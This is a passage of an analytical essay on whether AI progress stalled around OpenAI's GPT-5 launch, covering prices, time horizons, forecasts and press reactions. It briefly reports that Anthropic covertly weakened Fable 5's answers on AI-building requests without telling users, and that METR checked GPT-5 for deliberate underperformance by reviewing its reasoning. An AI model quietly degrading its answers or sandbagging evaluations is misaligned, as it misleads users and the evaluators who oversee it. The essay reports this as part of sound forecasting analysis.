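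The evidence therefore favours the second explanation, though it partly supports the first. Interconnects took the falling prices of 2025 as a sign that "we cannot just brute-force scale our way to much stronger systems", and GPT-4.5 supports that view, since pretraining alone had become a poor use of money. This doesn't show that the frontier had stalled, because o1 already scored 5 points above GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's scale when GPT-4.5 came out.

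A company that has just found a cheap way to improve its models will often choose a small model even when progress is on trend. If this raises the probability of a cheap launch in that case from 0.5 to 0.7 in the example, the ratio for a cheap and weak launch becomes 0.72/0.42, or about 1.7, and the estimated probability of a stall rises to 30% instead of 37.5%.

### Would a rival have sold something better?

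Critics can also argue that competition should keep the best product on the market close to the best model in existence, because any company with a much better model would sell it to take its rivals' customers. The shorter lags since 2022 are consistent with this argument, which requires only one company that is both ahead and willing to sell. But that company would need spare chips, a price that covers its costs, no safety reason to wait and no fear of helping its competitors.

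A chip shortage explains why a model is missing from the free app much better than it explains why nobody can buy it at all, because a company short of chips can charge a high price and serve few people. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5 while it was out of GPUs. Capacity is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

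The price has to cover testing, support and maintenance for each model as well as electricity and chips, and researchers can't use the GPUs that serve a few enthusiasts. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 in July 2025 even though it had willing buyers. For the developer who thought it far better than anything else, the best available product got worse that month, even though OpenAI still knew how to build GPT-4.5.

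Safety restrictions can keep a model from most customers at any price. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.1 in this way. Companies may also hesitate to sell a tool that helps others build competing AI. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it weakened the model's answers to requests about building highly capable AI, such as designing a pretraining pipeline, without telling users. Developers and researchers criticised this sharply, and Anthropic later modified the restriction, *Behold Mythos!* reports. Anthropic's motive may have been safety more than rivalry, but a competitor who tested Fable 5 on AI research in its first days would have underestimated the model.

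Competition can also make products weaker by forcing companies to release them early. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI shipped a small model with the new training in August because a larger one would have taken too long. The competition argument works best for models that are cheap to run, harmless and ready for customers. It is a reasonable guide to the best AI that companies can sell at a profit, but much less useful for judging the best AI that exists.

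### The same quality at a lower price

A new product that is cheaper than the last one but no better is a different kind of progress, though it can look like a failure to make any. When OpenAI matched GPT-4.5 at a small fraction of the price, it could use the savings to serve more people, let the model think for longer or run more experiments. Many of the methods that make a small model as good as an older large one can also improve the next large model.

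Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. In its example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 but 5 million with GPT-5.2 at low effort that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell less than token use did, by about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Better training, shorter reasoning, more efficient software and newer chips all contributed.

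An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found much faster price declines, between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and the score, including 40-fold for GPT-4's level on a set of PhD-level science questions. Epoch has since called that analysis poor evidence, because it left out the cost of long reasoning and was unusually vulnerable to distortion by models tuned to the benchmarks. Even the lower range may be too high for everyday use, since small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work. A company can also cut its price without any technical advance by accepting a smaller profit.

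Falling prices alone don't disprove a stall in AI capability. Pocket calculators became far cheaper over the decades and still can't prove theorems. A critic can accept every figure above and still argue that the most capable models have stopped improving, though it would be hard to argue that AI research has stopped producing results.

### Ord's argument about the cost of AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord raises the opposite worry, that the best models keep improving only because companies spend more and more on running them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, likewise warn that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models, so the scores may misrepresent how much capability a dollar buys.

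Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, starts from METR's time horizons, which measure the longest tasks that a model completes half the time. METR lets each model use as much computation as it can benefit from. Ord asks what this costs per hour of human work replaced:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's time horizon / time a skilled human needs for it

Ord read the costs off a METR chart and found that each model is cheapest per hour at a certain task length, beyond which longer tasks cost more and more per hour. Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its cheapest and $13 an hour near its limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which matched the hourly cost of the human engineers on the chart. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher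 hourly costs. Ord compares the record time horizons to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

Ord calls this moderate evidence and lists several weaknesses. The sample of models is small, and METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, so the true figures could be several times lower. The method may also overstate hourly costs, because the chart shows the budget per task that a model needs to reach a given horizon, and a model may finish most tasks for much less.

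Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, helps mainly by letting models make use of longer reasoning. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but long reasoning adds a cost to every request. In OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times as much reasoning raised a mathematics score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, gaining 60 points through training alone would take about two such increases, or 10,000 times the compute.

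Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that OpenAI's chart has few data points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that a better training algorithm in a later study more than doubled the gain from each increase. Its main criticism was that Ord compared models that were the best of their day, so the analysis couldn't capture how much cheaper each capability became afterwards. If an AI system could first build a complex web interface for $50,000, a tenfold annual decline would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

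### What AI can do at all and what it can do cheaply

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because the newest capability may be very expensive while last year's gets cheap. The wait between the two depends on how overpriced a capability is when it first appears. If it costs K times what customers will pay, and its price falls by a factor of r each year, then

wait in years = log K / log r

A capability that starts out 100 times too expensive becomes affordable after two years if prices fall tenfold a year, and after nearly three if they fall fivefold. If each new capability started out too expensive by the same factor, and prices kept falling at the same rate, affordable products would trail the frontier by a fixed amount of time and improve at the same speed.

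Ord worries that K is rising. Suppose it doubles every year while prices fall fivefold. Each year's new capabilities then take about five months longer to become affordable than the previous year's, and affordable products improve at only 70% of the frontier's speed. Customers could be disappointed for years, and be right about the products they were buying, even if frontier capability stayed exactly on trend.

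Whether AI's low-cost performance or its best performance matters depends on the question. A disappointing product is good evidence for forecasting how many office jobs AI will take over, because that depends on what AI can do cheaply and repeatedly. But to judge whether AI can find a proof or a dangerous software flaw, we need to know what it can do at all. It has to make such a discovery only once, and a wealthy company or government may pay thousands of times more for it than any subscriber would.

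## The GPT-5 launch and what followed

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. Within days, some observers had declared that AI progress was running out, while others saw the release as an ordinary step in steady progress. Much of the disagreement arose because they were comparing GPT-5 with different things.

### Expectations and release

By 2025, people expected each new number in OpenAI's GPT series to bring a leap in capability. In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford recalls that GPT-2 was the first model to write coherent paragraphs and that GPT-4 could pass a bar exam. Effective compute had supposedly grown tenfold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and tenfold again to GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 should have been another ten times bigger. Wildeford doubted that OpenAI would have enough chips for that before the end of the year.

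Sam Altman raised expectations further by saying that the new model scared him and that using it was like having an adviser with a PhD in any subject, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*.

OpenAI had built the product to be affordable. Developers paid $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Lovely puts the average price for a typical mix of input and output at $3.44 per million tokens, compared with $37.50 for GPT-4. Wildeford estimates that about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. These users now got a better model than before.

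The launch went badly. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, noted mislabelled charts and bugs in the live demonstrations. The router was broken for part of the first day. Roop reported in *Why GPT-5 Fell Short of the Hype* (2025) that OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning and had to start restoring them within a day because users protested.

### GPT-5 against the trend

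The most useful test result, GPT-5's time horizon, came out with the launch. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and times them, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

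GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The previous record was Grok 4's 1 hour 50 minutes, and o3's was 1 hour 32 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Wildeford's model had predicted 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours, so the result was a little low but well within range. METR had tested GPT-5 before its release and used another AI to review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

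Other results were mixed. According to Wildeford, GPT-5 improved on FrontierMath in line with the trend and roughly tied with Gemini and Grok on PhD-level science questions. It didn't beat Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and it scored below Claude Opus 4.1 in Epoch AI's run of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. It took first place on LMArena, where people vote on anonymous answers, but Wildeford thinks most voters can no longer tell a good model from a great one.

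How big a step GPT-5 was depends on the starting point. The table uses scores and time horizons that Epoch AI compiled later in 2025.

| GPT-5 compared with | Time between releases | Gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Time horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29 months | 24.2 points | 26 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 9 months | 20.2 points | 15 |
| o1 | 8 months | 7.7 points | 3.5 |
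| o3 | 4 months | 3.2 points | 1.5 |

People who had only used GPT-4o could see a large improvement if they turned on GPT-5's thinking mode, while those who had been using o3 saw a modest one. Wildeford thought OpenAI should have given the name GPT-5 to o1, which would have put the large improvement in 2024 and made the August 2025 release look like a routine update.

GPT-5 was also close to the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The trend line, extended back from November 2026, passes through GPT-5's score of about 150 in early August 2025. GPT-5's gain over o3 was about one point smaller than the trend predicts, but Epoch AI's margin of error for o3 is larger than that difference.

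### The case that progress was slowing

New Scientist's headline was "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". The New Yorker's was "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had long criticised the idea that ever larger models would lead to human-level AI, told the Financial Times that GPT-5 had been the icon of that approach "and it didn't work". Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face said that people had expected "something totally new" and hadn't got it.

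New Scientist made the most specific argument. Its reporter, Alex Wilkins, wrote that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. When Lovely asked which ones, Wilkins named two. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, scores had risen from 44% to 86% with GPT-4 and by only a few points since. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

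GPT-4 left little room for improvement on these tests, with only 14 points still to gain on MMLU. On HumanEval, GPT-4 eliminated two thirds of GPT-3's errors and GPT-5 eliminated four fifths of GPT-4's, so GPT-5 made the bigger improvement as measured by the share of errors eliminated.

Time horizons have no fixed upper limit. They rose 36-fold from GPT-3 (9 seconds) to GPT-4 (about 5 minutes), then 26-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which Lovely concedes is a relative slowdown. But the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was also shorter. The horizon doubled about every six and a half months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and about every six months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

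This comparison slightly overstates GPT-5's progress, because equal multiples aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. GPT-5's gains included most of that range, while much of GPT-4's came on tasks shorter than 2 minutes. Epoch AI's scores also partly support the sceptics' view. GPT-4 scored 21 points higher than InstructGPT, a January 2022 version of GPT-3, after only 14 months, while GPT-5 took 29 months to add another 24. However, InstructGPT's score is very uncertain, with a range of more than 30 points.

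Critics could reasonably say that GPT-5 was no bigger a leap than GPT-4, and perhaps a smaller one. The available tests gave much weaker support to the claim that progress had recently slowed. Epoch AI's analysis of four years of scores later found that progress had sped up from April 2024.

### The case that observers misread the launch

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had botched and overhyped the launch. His *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* compared the reaction with the panic of January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model. Many people overestimated r1, he argued, because of a misleadingly low cost figure, a pleasant app and good timing, and they underestimated GPT-5 for the opposite reasons. They assumed that it had cost far more than it had, and their first experience of it was poor. Many judged the fast model when they should have judged GPT-5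 Thinking. Observers also gave GPT-5 no credit for most of the gains since GPT-4, because o1 and o3 had already delivered them.

The comparison with r1 explains why opinion could swing too far, but it doesn't show how good GPT-5 was. Wildeford's evidence is more useful for judging that because it includes people who tested the strong version. The mathematician Daniel Litt found no noticeable improvement in mathematical work, and the forecaster Jesse Richardson didn't find GPT-5 good at predicting elections. Neither complaint is about the router or the free plan. Wildeford concluded that GPT-5 was a small improvement for experts and a large one for ordinary users.

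Lambert also placed GPT-5 on the existing trend line, with "nothing like a step change", and expected steady progress for another 6 to 18 months. Lambert and Wildeford both thought the launch was evidence against the hypothesis that AI was about to take off very quickly. After OpenAI's o3 demonstration in December 2024, some people had expected reinforcement learning to produce explosive gains during 2025. Wildeford argued that if they had been right, GPT-5 would have been a much bigger improvement than it was.

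Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, offered an explanation that allows for both impressions. As Mowshowitz summarises it, AI at any given price and speed improves steadily, but the improvement looks faster in thinking models than in quick ones, and faster still in Pro versions and unreleased models. The Financial Times originally quoted Brundage as saying only that it made sense for people to focus on applications instead of abstract ideas like artificial general intelligence (AGI). After he complained, it added his next sentence, which said that the technology was still advancing very rapidly.

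### Washington and the forecasters

Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that predictions of mass job loss were as overhyped as AGI. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, reported that people there who barely used AI were already asking what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. The Financial Times cited analysts who said Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and was focusing on selling American chips and models abroad.

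Lovely links this mood to President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. The timing doesn't support much of a link, since Nvidia had announced in July that it expected to get the licences. Mowshowitz makes the same point about the administration's wider policy, which had favoured market share for months before GPT-5 gave officials a new argument for it.

Professional AI forecasters mostly changed their minds less. Wildeford kept a median date of 2033 for AGI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research moved modestly towards later dates because progress in 2025 had been far slower than in the most aggressive scenarios. The largest swing was on the betting site Polymarket, where OpenAI had been the favourite to have the best model at the end of August. Its odds fell sharply during the launch presentation, and Google became the favourite. But the bet was on which company would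 lead a ranking, so OpenAI could lose it even if frontier AI kept improving.

### The olympiad model

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had an unreleased model that was better at mathematics. On 19 July, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei had announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Like the human contestants, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Former medallists hired by OpenAI graded its proofs. Wei said that GPT-5 was coming soon but was a different model, and that OpenAI didn't plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months.

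Google DeepMind achieved the same score, which the olympiad's graders confirmed. On 1 August it began offering a faster version of its model to subscribers on its most expensive plan, but that version reached only bronze level in Google's tests. In late November, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that it said had reached gold level on the same problems. The public therefore waited about four months for a model of comparable ability.

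The olympiad result is the best evidence that OpenAI's best internal model was ahead of GPT-5 when GPT-5 launched. But it covers only one subject, and nobody outside OpenAI knew what the model cost to run or whether it was better at anything else. A week after the launch, Altman said OpenAI had better models it couldn't offer. This suggested a broader lead, but he didn't say how large it was.

### From GPT-5 to November 2026

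If the frontier had stalled in August 2025, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index since then would have stayed near GPT-5's. The table compares later models' gains over GPT-5 with the gains that a steady rise of 14 points a year would have produced.

| Model | Released | Points above GPT-5 | Expected at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 5 | 5 |
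| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 19 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 24 | 18 |

The frontier gained as many points in the 15 months after GPT-5 as it had in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The scores come from different versions of the index, so differences of a few points mean little. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 points, three fewer than Epoch AI did in November. The 14-point rate was also fitted partly to these same models. But no plausible revision would show that progress had stalled.

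Time horizons grew even faster. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, in line with METR's original trend, they would have reached about 10 hours by then.

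METR's estimates of long time horizons are rough. When it revised its test in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours. The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

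The more serious doubt is whether tests with checkable answers represent ordinary work. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

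*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest version of this case, using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. Extrapolated benchmark trends imply that the best models of 1 September should have completed 80% of tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam's central estimate of that task length is about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data, which is 133 times shorter, and about 9 minutes from Google's. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, may be ahead of both companies. Even so, the gap is large enough that customers who have noticed only slow improvement in messy everyday work may be right about that work.

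### How the predictions fared

The interpretations of the launch that cited specific numbers are the easiest to check. Commenters under tdo's post compared GPT-5 with AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified reaches 85% by the end of August 2025. The actual best score at that point was about 75%. The scenario's fastest curve also put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and the commenter β-redex doubted that any model would reach eight times that by then.

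The doubt was justified. The longest time horizon METR had measured by mid-January was Opus 4.5's, at 4 hours 49 minutes, and that was under the easier 50% standard. Horizons are much shorter at the 80% standard. GPT-5's 80% horizon, for example, is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon.

Lambert and Wildeford were therefore right that no explosive takeoff was under way in 2025. But Lambert expected benchmark gains to come "a bit more slowly", and they came faster. The hypothesis weakened by GPT-5 has since regained support. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed perhaps 80% of the roughly twofold speedup in Anthropic's progress to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

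The speedup surprised even them. Three months earlier, under their most aggressive model, such a speedup had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect AI to be able to replace all of a company's human researchers sometime in 2027. Much of this depends on one report, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The articles that claimed progress was slowing gave no figures, but a slowdown should have put later models below the old trend line, and by the autumn of 2026 they were above it. Marcus's remark is harder to test because nobody claims that GPT-5 was AGI, and the quoted part doesn't specify what a successor would have to do to prove him wrong. Mowshowitz and Lovely correctly predicted that rapid progress would continue, but the prediction was fairly safe because they didn't say how rapid.

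People who expected fast progress have also made errors. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November figure of 27 hours suggests her original forecast was about right. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. That slowdown hasn't arrived yet, since the horizon is still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

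### What the first week's evidence supported

People who judged GPT-5 in August 2025 are more fairly assessed by what they could have known by 14 August than with hindsight. They knew the price, which showed that OpenAI had built GPT-5 to be cheap to serve, and from the second day they knew about the broken router. They also knew that OpenAI had withdrawn the much larger GPT-4.5 from developers in July, which was some evidence that bigger models weren't worth their cost. And they had METR's result. They didn't have the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI introduced that autumn, or Epoch AI's explanation of why OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

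The earlier worked example started with a 20% belief that progress had stalled and gave likelihood ratios for several kinds of weak launch. To add METR's result, suppose the chance of a new record close to the predicted horizon was 0.6 if progress was on trend and 0.3 if it had stalled. The result then halves the odds of a stall. The numbers are invented, with a modest gap between them because METR's range for GPT-5, from 1 hour 7 minutes to 4 hours 31 minutes, easily includes the previous record.

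| What the observer believes about the launch | Likelihood ratio of the weak launch | Belief in a stall after the weak launch | After METR's result as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broken router explains most of the disappointment | 1.06 | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-5 was cheap for reasons unrelated to progress | 1.5 | 27% | 16% |
| OpenAI may have chosen a cheap model because larger ones had stopped paying off, but better training methods also favoured one | 1.7 | 30% | 18% |
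| OpenAI may have chosen a cheap model because larger ones had stopped paying off, and better methods explain little | 2.4 | 37.5% | 23% |
| GPT-5 was the best model OpenAI could build | 4.5 | 53% | 36% |

The third and fourth rows fit the first week's evidence best, because the withdrawal of GPT-4.5 was public and the router fault was brief. In those rows, an observer who considered both the reception and METR's test should have ended close to the original 20%, as Wildeford in effect did.

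Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that the reception and the test result were independent, but both depended on how good GPT-5 was. Once a direct test has measured the model, a bad reception mainly shows how much people had hoped for, so the final figures in the table are probably a little too high.

It was a mistake to treat GPT-5 as the limit of what OpenAI could do, as in the last row, because the olympiad announcement had already shown that the company could build a model that was better in at least one field.

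Later progress doesn't prove that a sceptic's update was unreasonable. Someone who raised the chance of a stall to 30% still expected progress to continue, and even well-calibrated beliefs held at 53% are wrong nearly half the time. Continued progress favours the 30% estimate over a 53% estimate by a ratio of only 1.5 (70% to 47%), which is about as strong as the evidence for a stall from a weak launch of a cheap product.

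The record since GPT-5's launch on 7 August 2025 is strong evidence about the rate of progress, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI was holding back that day. Companies trained most of the later models after that date, so the frontier could have been exactly at GPT-5's level at launch and still have reached 174 points by November 2026. The evidence about the capability of OpenAI's unreleased models at launch is still mainly five solved olympiad problems and Altman's own statements.
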